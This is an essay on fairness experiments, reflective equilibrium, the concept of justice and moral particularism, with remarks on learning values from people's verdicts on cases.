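Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel showed in *On Dividing Justly* (1984) that people's judgements about a just division depend on whether the same numbers describe nutrition or taste. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to divide twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados between Jones and Smith. In one version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. About 82% of respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the other four with all the avocados, which provides each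 man with 800 milligrams. In another version, the men want the fruit for its taste. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and dislikes avocados, while Smith would pay up to fifty cents a pound for either. Only about 28% chose the same division in this version. The most common choice, at about 35%, gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the most total satisfaction but leaves Smith with half as much as Jones.

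Respondents agreed in cases about needs but gave varied answers in cases about tastes. This makes it harder to turn cases into data, because a dataset with only the numbers would make people appear to contradict themselves. A learner would also need the words "vitamin" and "likes", and training cases showing that those words affect people's judgements.

The Norwegian economists Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden, with Astri Drange Hole and Erik Sørensen, studied the role of effort and luck with real money in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007). Students in Bergen chose how much to invest, but the experimenters assigned each of them a high or a low rate of return, which quadrupled or doubled the investment. The students were then paired, and each proposed how to divide what the two had earned together. The economists compared three ideals of fairness. A strict egalitarian always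 divides equally. A libertarian gives each person what their own investment earned. A liberal egalitarian divides in proportion to the amounts invested and ignores the rates. The table applies the three ideals to some possible pairs, with amounts in Norwegian kroner.

| What the pair did (A and B) | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both invest 200 at the high rate | 800 / 800 | 800 / 800 | 800 / 800 |
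| A invests 200 and B 100, both at the low rate | 300 / 300 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Both invest 200, A at the high rate and B at the low | 600 / 600 | 600 / 600 | 800 / 400 |
| A invests 200 at the low rate and B 100 at the high | 400 / 400 | 533 / 267 | 400 / 400 |

All three ideals give the same answer for the first pair. For each of the other three pairs, two ideals give the same answer and the third differs, and it is a different ideal each time. An experimenter who used only pairs like the first would find perfect agreement about fairness among people who would disagree about the other pairs.

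The economists estimated that about 44% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38% liberal egalitarians and 18% libertarians. They had to infer these shares from the proposed divisions with a statistical model, because each student was dividing money between themselves and someone else and so had a reason to be greedy. A student who keeps 800 of 1,200 kroner may be a libertarian or may just want the money.

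Later studies removed that temptation by having people divide money between others. For *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited about a thousand Americans and a thousand Norwegians to split earnings between two people who had done real work online. Some participants learned that a lottery had decided which worker got the money, and others that the more productive worker had earned it. Roughly four in ten people in each country were what the economists call meritocrats, who accept inequality due to performance but not luck. About 35% of Norwegians and 15% of Americans wanted equal shares in both cases, while about 21% of Norwegians and 29% of Americans would accept the inequality in both. Each participant saw only one version, so the economists estimated the size of these groups by comparing people who had seen different versions,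 and could not tell which ideal a given person held.

*Fairness Across the World*, by the same three economists and Sørensen, extended this design to more than 65,000 people in sixty countries. The sample was far smaller than that of the Moral Machine website, which collected verdicts on driverless-car crashes from millions of people, but the polling company Gallup drew it to represent whole populations. People accepted more inequality when it came from merit than from luck, and the source of the inequality mattered more to them than the cost of removing it. How much the source mattered varied greatly from country to country. Most populations therefore lean the same way on luck and merit, but a large minority in any of them may reject the verdict that the average suggests.

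### Agreement that starts from a principle

Other experimenters have asked people to agree on a principle first. *Choosing Justice* (1992), by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments designed to imitate Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have. Groups of five students discussed several principles for distributing income and had to adopt one unanimously. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. Rawls thought people in this position would make the lowest income as high as possible, but only one of 81 groups did so. Ten groups chose to maximise the average income, and seven chose to do the same with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. The other 63, or 78%, chose to maximise the average income while guaranteeing everyone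 a minimum.

The students were strangers, yet they could unanimously adopt a principle of distributive justice in one session, which counts against the view that people agree on cases and never on principles. But the task made agreement easier, because the students chose from a short list and had reason to want a decision. A group that chose a guaranteed minimum also had to name the amount, and the amounts differed considerably between groups. Two groups that adopted the same principle could therefore disagree about whether a particular income was too low, much as Ruth and Hana both believe in dividing by hours but disagree about which hours count.

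*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People joined a group whose members harvested trees, some from much better plots than others. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either helping the worst-off member or maximising the group's total harvest. Participants behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know which plot they would get, chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did know, though many still chose to maximise the total harvest. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, and the researchers traced the effect to reasoning about fairness rather than to dislike of risk.

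### Verdicts and principles in the same people

None of these experiments compared the same people's agreement about cases with their agreement about principles. Robinson and Kurzban collected rankings, Frohlich and Oppenheimer collected principles, and the Norwegian economists inferred the principles from the divisions. *W* for a ranking of crimes and the percentage of groups that choose a guaranteed income are also on different scales, so comparing them can't show whether people agree more about cases.

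In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) tested whether people punish to give offenders what they deserve or to deter crime. In their first study, 336 participants responded strongly to the seriousness of an offence but hardly at all to how likely the police were to detect it, which should matter a great deal to someone who wants to deter crime. A later study in the same article also asked participants what they thought of desert and deterrence as theories of punishment. Many strongly favoured deterrence but still chose sentences based on what the offender deserved. A system that learned from the principle they stated would punish quite differently from one that learned from their sentences, and it is not obvious which system the participants would prefer on reflection.

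Machidon and colleagues come closest to making the missing comparison, but they had only five judges, and some of the gap they found between verdicts and principles is due to the format.

*When justice matters* (2007) gives a philosophical reason to expect such a gap. Infinitely many theories will fit any set of data, so people who agree on particular cases will probably still disagree about how to combine them into a theory. That may well be true of complete theories of justice, but it is doubtful for low-level principles, since almost everyone seems to accept that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm. People also disagree about many cases. They rank core crimes by seriousness in nearly the same order, but disagree about how many years a burglar should serve and whether a worker who had bad luck should get less than one who had good luck. A fair test would give the same people both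 the cases and the principles, and would include the pairs in the first row of the table and the last three.

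## Whether shared verdicts amount to a shared idea of justice

Suppose somebody ran that test and found that people agreed about most of the cases but few of the principles. They might all have the same idea of justice and be bad at putting it into words, or they might have several ideas of justice that happen to overlap. Which is right depends on what gives the word "just" its meaning. If the meaning comes from the things people apply the word to, agreement on cases is most of what a shared idea requires. If it comes from principles, Ruth and Omar may have meant different things when they both called 200 pounds fair.

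### Socrates and the demand for a definition

Plato's *Euthyphro* centres on an unusually awkward case. A labourer on Euthyphro's family farm got drunk and killed a servant. Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask what to do with him, but the labourer died of cold and hunger before the answer came. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder. His family thinks it is impious for a son to do that, while Euthyphro is certain that it is pious.

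Socrates asks him what piety is, and Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now. Socrates objects that he didn't ask for two or three examples. He wants the general idea that makes every pious act pious, so that he can measure any action against it. Plato's *Meno* contains a similar exchange about virtue. Meno lists the virtues of a man, a woman, a child and so on, and Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and got a swarm. Bees come in many kinds but are all alike in being bees, and he wants to know what makes virtues alike. (Some philosophers deny that just acts share any pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms, a claim known as shapelessness.)

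Euthyphro later accepts the definition that what all the gods love is pious, what they all hate is impious, and what divides them is both or neither. Dataset designers follow much the same rule when they keep only the items their judges agree on. Socrates then asks whether the gods love a pious act because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. Socrates points out that being loved by all the gods is then only an attribute of piety and doesn't explain what piety is. Similarly, in the market stall example, if Ruth and Omar both approve of the split because it is fair, their approval is at best a sign of its fairness. Something else makes it fair, and they disagree about what that is.

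In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of a fallacy, which *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) describes. According to Geach, Socrates held that nobody can know that a word applies to something without having a general criterion for applying it, and that examples are no use for finding the criterion, which leaves anyone who believes both with no way to begin. Geach thought it obvious that people know a great deal without being able to define their terms. If they agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can test examples against it. The discussion is "bound to be abortive" only when they agree on neither, because then they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

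Ruth and Omar are in a good position by Geach's standard, because they agree on an example. But Geach writes as if searching for a criterion would lead them to only one, and Mina gets 200 pounds under at least two.

Scholars still dispute whether Socrates held the view that Geach attacked. Wolfsdorf separates two claims. One is that someone who does not know what virtue is cannot know what it is like, for instance whether it can be taught. Socrates makes this claim in *Meno*, where he says he could hardly tell whether Meno was handsome if he knew nothing at all about him. The other is that someone who does not know what virtue is cannot recognise any instance of it. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think Socrates held only the weaker view that people need a definition before they can judge such cases in general. Wolfsdorf disagrees, partly because Socrates in *Hippias Major* reproaches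 himself for calling anything beautiful when he cannot say what beauty is. William Prior, in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998), argues that the view is an innocent consequence of Plato's theory of knowledge, not a fallacy.

Whatever Socrates believed, the weaker principle is much more plausible. On this principle, people can recognise plain injustices without a definition but may still need one for the case of the man in the ditch. This roughly matches Robinson and Kurzban's findings about core and contested crimes.

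### Starting from cases or from criteria

The difficulty also arises outside ethics. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982) explains it with a pile of apples. Anyone can sort good apples from bad because people already know how good apples look and taste. Sorting good beliefs from bad is harder. It requires a reliable method, but to check that a method reliably picks out good beliefs, a person must already know which beliefs are good.

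Chisholm distinguishes three responses. A sceptic concludes that nobody can begin. A "methodist" starts with a criterion, as the empiricists did when they accepted only beliefs derived from sense experience. A "particularist" starts with particular things that people plainly know, such as that this is a hand, and works out criteria from them. Chisholm favours particularism, although he admits that he can't defend it without begging the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* puts the difficulty more strongly, arguing that a particularist who gives a reason for trusting the starting cases is no longer simply starting from them.

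Chisholm's particularism is a view about where knowledge begins. It differs from moral particularism, which denies that right and wrong depend on general principles. Someone who generalised from verdicts on particular cases to an exceptionless moral principle would be a particularist in Chisholm's sense but a generalist about morality.

The philosopher Michael DePaul has stated a moral version of the problem as two questions, one about which actions are right and the other about the criteria of right action. Value learning from verdicts is particularist, since it treats the verdicts as given and looks for a standard that fits them. The charge that this begs the question has some practical force. The United States Sentencing Commission, for example, started from past sentences, some of which may have been prejudiced. To remove those first, it would have needed a criterion of prejudice, and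 someone could have asked where that criterion came from.

Chisholm holds that we should trust our senses unless we have a reason not to on a particular occasion, such as having been drugged. John Rawls took a similar approach to moral judgements.

### Considered judgements

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics" (1951), Rawls proposed to start from the verdicts of competent judges, people of ordinary intelligence who know the relevant facts and can sympathise with everybody involved. He counted only their *considered judgements*. The judge must have looked into the case, have nothing to gain or lose by the verdict, feel certain of it, and have reached it without consciously applying a principle. Rawls then looked for a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts, case by case.

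Rawls's 1951 method closely resembles training a learner on judged cases. In his notes to *The Problem of the Criterion and Coherence Methods in Ethics* (DePaul, 1988), DePaul classes it as particularism in Chisholm's sense, because Rawls begins only from particular judgements. The ban on applying principles makes sense because if Ruth had worked out 200 pounds by dividing according to hours, her verdict could hardly count as independent evidence for that principle.

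By *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had relaxed some of these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises them as requiring that people making considered judgements be able to reach the right decision, want to reach it, and be in suitable circumstances for doing so. Mina and Paul would be poor judges of their own case because they want the money, as would the Bergen students who divided earnings between themselves and a partner. Rawls now also allowed general judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, which someone may be as sure of as any verdict on a single case.

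Rawls also set aside judgements that people make hesitantly. Joseph Raz objected that even if a hesitant judgement is unlikely to survive, lack of confidence is a poor reason for leaving it out at the start. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right convictions who feels some faint attraction to equality. Leaving out this person's hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have moderated the rest. A dataset that dropped every verdict marked "unsure" would have the same fault.

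### Reaching equilibrium

In rough outline, someone using the method of reflective equilibrium starts with her considered judgements and looks for principles that account for them and also cover cases she hasn't judged. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may change either one, and she goes on adjusting until they fit. If she makes only minor changes to the judgements she began with, she has reached a *narrow* equilibrium. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider them all.

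DePaul thinks this method avoids the choice between starting from cases and starting from principles. It doesn't guarantee that two people will reach the same conclusions, even if they start from the same verdicts.

Suppose Ruth and Omar had no principles yet, but agreed on how to split a stall's takings in two cases. In each case, the stall takes 300 pounds and the two partners have households of the same size. At the first stall, one partner works eight hours and the other chooses to work only four, and Ruth and Omar both say the split should be 200 and 100. At the second stall, the hours are the same, but the partner who works four stops because she breaks her wrist at noon, and they both say 150 each. Dividing by hours gives 200 and 100 at both stalls, and dividing by household size gives 150 each at both, so neither principle fits both verdicts.

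Ruth finds the argument for rewarding work more convincing. She decides that the extra 50 pounds for the injured partner was kindness rather than justice, and withdraws that verdict. Omar decides that paying by the hour is only a useful way to get people to turn up, and withdraws the verdict on hourly pay. Hana keeps both verdicts and adopts a longer principle, which divides by hours but counts hours lost to injury as hours worked. All three now have a principle that fits every verdict they still hold. Different arguments persuaded them, and they differ in how much complexity they would accept to save a verdict.

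Rawls acknowledged that the course of a person's reflection might affect where it ends. The encyclopedia cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) in which professional philosophers' judgements changed with the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced these effects. A person in wide equilibrium could learn about them and try to correct for them. But Ruth might still have ended up with Omar's principle if she had started with the broken wrist.

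The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends that two people who disagree retrace their steps to see where they diverged. They may discover that one of them made a worse decision. If they don't, Scanlon would say that their conflicting views can be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism and not relativism. This position doesn't settle how much money Mina gets. Rawls later hoped that people's different equilibria would converge on the same political principles, in an overlapping consensus.

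A principle may also fit all of a person's judgements by accident. DePaul's example is the statement that all killings of Jews at Auschwitz in 1944 were wrong. The statement is true, but the time and place did not make the killings wrong. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea of wide equilibrium, would test a principle against independently supported background theories, while DePaul suggests that considering enough cases may expose the accident. A learner trained only on verdicts has to rely on more cases, which help only if they are varied enough.

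The political theorist Alice Baderin has proposed that philosophers use the public's judgements about cases but not its theories. The public's verdicts are useful because they don't depend on the philosophers' own principles. But then only the principles get adjusted, because the people who gave the verdicts never get to reconsider them. Most datasets have the same limitation, so Ruth's original verdict on the broken wrist would stay in the record even after she had withdrawn it.

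### The flute and the incomplete ranking

In Sen's example, three children quarrel over a flute. Anne can play it, Bob has no other toys and Carla made it. The children don't dispute these facts, and Sen remarks that each child's case would look strong to somebody who heard only that one. The review in The Independent names the values at stake as human fulfilment, the removal of poverty and people's entitlement to the products of their labour. Most people care about all three, so a single judge may be as divided as a group of philosophers.

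The claims conflict because Sen gave each advantage to a different child. There are 27 ways of distributing three advantages among three children. In three of them, one child has every advantage, and all three principles support that child. In 18, two principles support one child and the third supports another, and in the remaining six, each principle supports a different child. So if the advantages were distributed at random, three people who each followed a different principle would all agree in one case out of nine.

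Sen uses the example to argue against theories of a perfectly just society. He thinks people can identify injustices and rank the available options without such a theory. Gilardone (2019) reads him as looking for partial agreements, reached through public reasoning, instead of defending one theory over the others.

To see how the ranking can work, suppose there is a fourth child, Dan, who is rich, cannot play the flute and had no part in making it. Each of the other children has a better claim than Dan on one principle and at least as good a claim on the other two. Everybody can therefore agree that Dan should not get the flute, even though they disagree about who should. Option *a* ranks above option *b* if at least one principle ranks *a* higher and none ranks *b* higher. If the principles conflict, the two options stay unranked. On the second Saturday at the market, when Ruth would give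 Mina 100 pounds and Omar would give 200, the rule would reject 50 pounds and 250 pounds as worse by both friends' standards, and leave everything from 100 to 200 open.

But Dan came last because three principles counted against him, so the ranking did need principles. Sen compares his method to judging which of two mountains is higher, which doesn't require knowing that Everest is the highest. It does require agreement on how to measure height. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, refers to Martijn Boot's work on the need for a "covering value", a common respect in which to compare the options. This is a good objection to the view that people can rank injustices without any general standard, but a weaker one to Sen, who relies on several standards and objects only to the demand for a complete theory.

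In a different reply, John Simmons argued that climbing the higher of two nearby peaks may, in the long run, lead a society away from the highest one. Berg illustrates this with a proposal to seed the ocean with iron filings, which would feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. Anyone comparing two otherwise similar societies would choose the one with no iron in its sea, but that choice would be a mistake if seeding turned out to be the best way to deal with climate change. In a passage Berg quotes, Valentini accepts that nobody needs an account of perfect justice to condemn arbitrary arrest, but calls the observation "rather inconsequential".

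Berg agrees with Sen that people won't agree on a complete theory of justice. She proposes that they agree on concrete features of an ideal society while disagreeing about the theory behind them. This extends Sunstein's method from court rulings to long-term goals. She concedes that it is a poor way to discover which ideal is justified.

### What Ruth and Omar have in common

Rawls, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguished the *concept* of justice, which people with rival principles might share, from their different *conceptions* of it. In *A Theory of Justice* he says that people with different conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Each conception then specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance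 is proper. Ruth and Omar could both accept this formula, but it is itself a very abstract principle, so their accepting it would not show that shared verdicts are enough for a shared concept. Showing that would take a further argument, such as the following.

1. People can mean the same thing by a word without agreeing on a definition.
2. Broad agreement about what the word applies to is enough.
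3. People agree broadly about what is just and unjust, at least in plain cases.
4. Therefore they share a concept of justice, whatever principles they hold.

Geach defends the opening premise. The claim that people agree in plain cases is well supported for theft and violence, but less so for the effects of luck. The weak point is the claim that agreement in application is enough for a shared idea of justice. Its defenders often cite section 242 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein observes that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. In his example, people who used the same rulers in the same way but kept getting different lengths would not be doing what we call measuring. Agreement in judgements is therefore necessary for a shared language, but it doesn't follow that it is sufficient.

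W. B. Gallie added further conditions in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956). He thought people argue endlessly about art, democracy and social justice because these concepts are complex as well as evaluative, and rival users give different weight to their parts. In his view, the rivals still share a concept if they trace it back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept, and if each recognises that others contest their use of it. It is hard to say what that exemplar is for justice.

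Dworkin's *Law's Empire* gives the same role to paradigms, cases that any plausible account has to explain. Dworkin imagines a society in which everyone assumes that courtesy requires men to stand when a woman enters the room. People there argue about the point of courtesy, and for a long time every theory has to account for this custom. Then women object that it is insulting, and a better theory of courtesy leaves it out. These people share a concept because they are all trying to work out what best justifies a common practice, so they can still share it after rejecting a paradigm. On this view, agreement on cases gives people a common subject to argue about, but to share the concept they must also take part in the argument.

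A critic could reply that Ruth and Omar were never talking about the same thing. A concept determines what it applies to, including cases that nobody has considered. Ruth and Omar would apply "fair" differently on the second Saturday, so they must have meant different things by it on the first. Similarly, two zoologists might use an invented word, "cordal", one to mean animals with a heart and the other to mean animals with kidneys. If every animal they have met has both, they will have agreed about every one without sharing a concept. Saul Kripke raised a deeper puzzle about whether anything in a person's past use of a word settles what they meant by it.

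This objection wrongly treats every lasting dispute about justice as a misunderstanding. The zoologists would stop arguing as soon as each learned what the other meant, but Ruth knows that Omar divides by household size and still thinks he is wrong about what is fair. If she used "fair" to mean only "in proportion to hours", Omar could agree that 100 pounds was fair in her sense and keep his own view.

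So Ruth and Omar probably share a concept of justice, but it doesn't tell them how to divide the money on the second Saturday. The critic is right that a new case requires something more definite. Ruth and Omar would need a common conception of justice, or at least a common view of which considerations matter in that case, and they have neither. The best evidence that they share even the concept is that they keep arguing after each learns the other's rule. A dataset containing only their verdicts on the first Saturday would omit that evidence and make them look just like the two zoologists.

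## Moral particularism and the claim that there are no exceptionless principles

Ruth and Omar each think a principle settles how to divide a stall's takings, but they disagree about which one. A moral particularist would say there may be no right principle. Hours might matter at one stall, household size at another and neither at a third, and a good judge could tell what matters at each without consulting a rule. Moral generalists hold that right and wrong, or our knowledge of them, depend on general principles.

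### What particularists deny

The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend generalism and reject five particularist claims in *Principled Ethics* (2006). The table follows the wording of a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and takes the claims' names from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

| Version | Claim |
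|---|---|
| Principle eliminativism | There are no true moral principles. |
| Principle scepticism | We have no good reason to think there are any. |
| Principled particularism | No finite set of principles captures every moral truth. |
| Anti-transcendental particularism | Moral thought and judgement are possible without a suitable supply of principles. |
| Principle abstinence | We ought not to rely on principles. |

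The first two differ as atheism differs from agnosticism. The third is compatible with many true principles. Richard Holton develops the third in his half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by Cullity and Holton. On this version, particularists hold that no finite set of finite principles, combined with a full non-moral description of any act, could entail all the true moral verdicts and no false ones. The claim is limited to finite sets and finite principles because particularists accept that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way, so an infinitely long list could pair every possible act with its verdict.

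Holton compares this with Kurt Gödel's proof that no finite set of axioms yields all the truths of arithmetic. Each truth still follows from some set of axioms. In the same way, every true verdict might follow from some set of true principles, even though no single set yields every true verdict. Ruth could then justify her verdict on one Saturday with a true principle without having one that covers every Saturday.

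Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, adopts the fourth version in *Ethics without Principles* (2004). In a review of the book, Chappell (2005) objects that this version, taken literally, is obviously true, in the way that it is possible to type a novel with your elbows. The interesting question is whether people can think *well* about morality without principles.

None of the five claims is about which principles people accept. A strict Kantian and a strict utilitarian are both generalists, but they disagree about the most basic principle. Two particularists who grew up in the same village might agree about every case they met. Everybody might accept the same principle even if it was false, they didn't need it, or it covered only some cases. Toulmin's commissioners probably weren't particularists, though they are easy to mistake for them. They gave rival principles for their recommendations,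 and people who do that usually believe that some principle is correct.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* treats disagreement as one of the main reasons for the view. It argues that brilliant philosophers have searched for moral principles for centuries without any proposal winning wide agreement, and that one obvious explanation is that no such principles exist. This argument is weak because philosophers also disagree about cases such as abortion, yet few particularists conclude that no verdict on abortion is correct. People also seem to agree on some modest principles, such as that deliberate harm is worse than careless harm. *Moral Particularism* claims only that the lack of agreement is a reason to doubt that there are moral principles until someone offers a better explanation.

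### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy's main argument concerns how reasons work, so it would be just as strong if everyone agreed. The first five steps below follow *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, and the last two follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

1. A reason for believing something in one situation may be no reason to believe it in another, or may be a reason to believe the opposite.
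2. Ordinary, non-moral reasons for action vary in the same way.
3. So do aesthetic reasons.
4. It would be very strange if moral reasons worked differently from all the others.
5. So a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against the act, in another.
6. Moral principles claim that some feature makes the same difference wherever it occurs.
7. So moral thought does not depend on a supply of moral principles.

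Step 5 is the *holism of reasons*. Dancy supports the first step with the example of a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken the drug, the fact that it looks red is a reason to believe it is blue. In ordinary action, the fact that a place will be nearly empty is sometimes a good reason to go there and sometimes a good reason to stay away. In poetry, a metaphor that works in one context can be trite in another.

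Dancy also argues for step 5 directly, using moral cases. If I borrow a book from you, that normally gives me a reason to return it to you. If I then discover that you stole it from the library, my having borrowed it from you gives me no reason to return it to *you*. In the casuists' example of the drunken neighbour who wants his axe back, by contrast, the borrower still has a reason to return the axe, but the danger outweighs it. He may owe his neighbour an explanation in the morning, whereas I owe the book thief nothing.

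To describe such cases, Dancy distinguishes a reason from an *enabling condition*, a fact that allows something else to be a reason without being a reason itself. If I promise to drive you to the airport, my promise is my reason for driving you. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is an enabling condition. It isn't part of my reason, but a forced promise would have given me no reason to drive you. A fact that prevents another from being a reason, such as the theft of the book, is a *disabler*. Other facts make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, I have a reason to help someone in trouble, and that reason may be stronger if I am the only other person around.

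Ruth and Omar could also use this vocabulary to deal with the partner who broke her wrist at noon. A particularist could keep both of their original verdicts without adopting any principle. She could say that the difference in hours was a reason for unequal shares when the partner chose to stop early, but that the injury disabled this reason at the other stall.

Critics of Dancy's cases usually reply that he has described only part of the reason. They say the full reason for returning a book is that I borrowed it from you *and it is rightfully yours*, and that this always counts in favour of returning it. Dancy answers that anyone who goes on adding conditions will end up describing the whole situation, which would be useless to someone deciding what to do. The handout gives a reason to doubt this, which is that it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions to add to any one of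 his cases.

Premise 4 is also open to attack. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, argues that a reason for action can still matter after a stronger reason defeats it. If I break a promise to you because of an emergency, I am right to break it, but I still owe you at least an apology. A defeated reason for belief may not matter in this way. Hooker is also unsure whether reasons for belief are holistic, but his main point is that no analogy with belief could persuade someone who already finds particularism about action incredible. This is a fair point about persuasion, but it does little to weaken the stolen book example, which persuades many people without any analogy.

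### Ross's contributory duties

The moderate alternative to Dancy's view comes from *The Right and the Good* (1930), by the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross thought there were several basic duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and making up for past wrongs. These duties have no fixed order of importance, so when two of them conflict, we have to judge which matters more in that case. Ross's principles were therefore *contributory*, meaning that if an act would break a promise, that always counts against it, although something else may count for more. He had no absolute principles, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong".

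Hooker, who defends a view of this kind, gives the example of a passer-by who can call an ambulance only by stealing somebody's change. Stealing the change is right. In Hooker's view, the fact that it is theft still counts against it, but the need for the ambulance heavily outweighs that fact.

If reasons simply added up, the difference between Ross and Dancy would be easy to write down. The total case for an act would be

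*s*₁*w*₁ + *s*₂*w*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where each *w* is the weight of one feature of the act, and each *s* is +1 if that feature favours the act and −1 if it counts against it. Ross lets the weights change from case to case but keeps the signs fixed. Dancy lets the signs change too, and allows them to be zero. The formula flatters both of them, since Ross offered no way to calculate the weights and Dancy denies that any finite rule combines reasons into verdicts. Selim Berker has argued that this denial is fatal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that without some rule for combining reasons, particularists cannot explain what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of an act.

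Ross's account of how people discover these duties resembles value learning from cases. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls make four, and eventually grasps that two and two must make four. Ross thought that people similarly notice that keeping one particular promise is right, then that keeping another is, and eventually grasp that promises count in general. Dancy agrees that people notice what is right in particular cases, but rejects the general principle. Hooker thinks the principles come first. He points out that parents tell children "lying is bad" rather than "lying is bad on this occasion", so almost everybody learned some general principles before judging any cases. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that principles are better evidence than cases, because parents can also teach false principles.

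### Principles that list their own exceptions

McKeever and Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument and deny that particularism follows from it. Consider this principle:

*If you have promised to do something, and nobody extorted the promise from you, then your promise is a reason to do it.*

This principle excludes extorted promises, so a promise to lend someone your car is a reason to lend it if you promised freely, but no reason if he threatened you with a knife. As holism says, having promised counts in one case and not in the other. Yet the principle covers both cases without exception, because it already mentions extortion. Other exceptions would need further clauses. Hooker's version also excludes promises obtained by deception and promises to do something immoral, and he thinks the remaining promises always give a reason to keep them.

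McKeever and Ridge add that Immanuel Kant, a clear example of a generalist, probably held a principle of this kind. On their reading, Kant thought that somebody's happiness counts in favour of an act if the moral law permits both the happiness and the means of getting it, and otherwise has no weight.

They are right that step 7 does not follow from holism alone. Dancy answers that even if holism is consistent with such principles, it would make them "cosmic accidents". Nothing in the nature of reasons requires the exceptions to the duty to keep promises to stop at three, or at thirty. If they do stop, that is luck, and moral philosophy should not be a search for coincidences. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being pleasure without malice, pleasure would count only when it was free of malice, and this would be no accident.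 Chappell turns the charge of accident against Dancy. If the fact that an act kills an innocent person counts against it in every imaginable case, then either this is an astounding fluke or it happens for a reason that somebody could state as a principle.

*A Defense of a Particularist Research Program* (Leibowitz, 2008) reconstructs a more ambitious argument from McKeever and Ridge. People sometimes know that an act is right. They can take in only so many facts, so in those cases the relevant reasons must be few enough to list. From such a list we can form the principle that any act with these features is right, provided that nothing in the situation stops them from being reasons and no other moral reasons are present. This principle has no exceptions, even if holism is true. Leibowitz replies that it adds little to the claim that two acts which differ morally must differ in some other way,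 which particularists already believe. A judge who wanted to use the principle on a new case would first have to settle the hard question of whether anything there stopped the features from counting as reasons.

The dispute is largely about how long the lists of exceptions are. The list looks short for promises, but its length is less clear for killing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a rule against killing needs an exception for self-defence, which needs a further exception for people who defend themselves with far more force than necessary. Nobody has shown that such a list must go on for ever, or that it must end. Holism therefore gives some support to the claim that moral thought doesn't need principles, but very little to the claim that there are none.

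### Whether injustice always counts against an act

Justice is a hard test for Dancy's particularism. We can easily imagine pleasure making an act worse, as when a crowd enjoys a hanging, but it is much harder to imagine an act being better because it is unjust. Hooker asks how the fact that an act would promote justice could ever fail to count in its favour.

A teacher who wants her class to understand unfairness gives all the sweets to the children with brown eyes. She chose that division because it was unfair, and a fair one would not have taught the lesson. Injustice seems here to count in favour of an act. A generalist can answer that the unfairness favours the division only as a means to teaching the lesson, and that it still counts against the division in its own right, which is why the teacher should hand out more sweets afterwards. The generalist's description seems better, because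 if she could have taught the same lesson with a story, she should have done that instead.

Particularists disagree about whether an act's being just always counts in its favour. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept that it does. Dancy thinks that nearly all concepts like justice can count for an act in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position between these, held by Rebecca Stangl. She thinks each virtue aims at a target and each vice is a tendency to miss one. On her view, an act's mercy can count against it if it makes the agent badly miss what justice requires, and in principle justice could count against an act in a similar way. But a vice always misses some target, so injustice never counts in an act's favour.

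Roger Crisp argues against particularism about reasons using words such as "unjust", whose evaluative direction is fixed. He observes that breaking the law is sometimes unjust and sometimes required by justice. Since lawbreaking can count for or against an act, while injustice always counts against it, he concludes that the injustice is the real reason and the lawbreaking only a sign of it. Cullity and Holton record this argument, but Cullity rejects it. He holds that some descriptive features can count either for or against an act, while others always count the same way.

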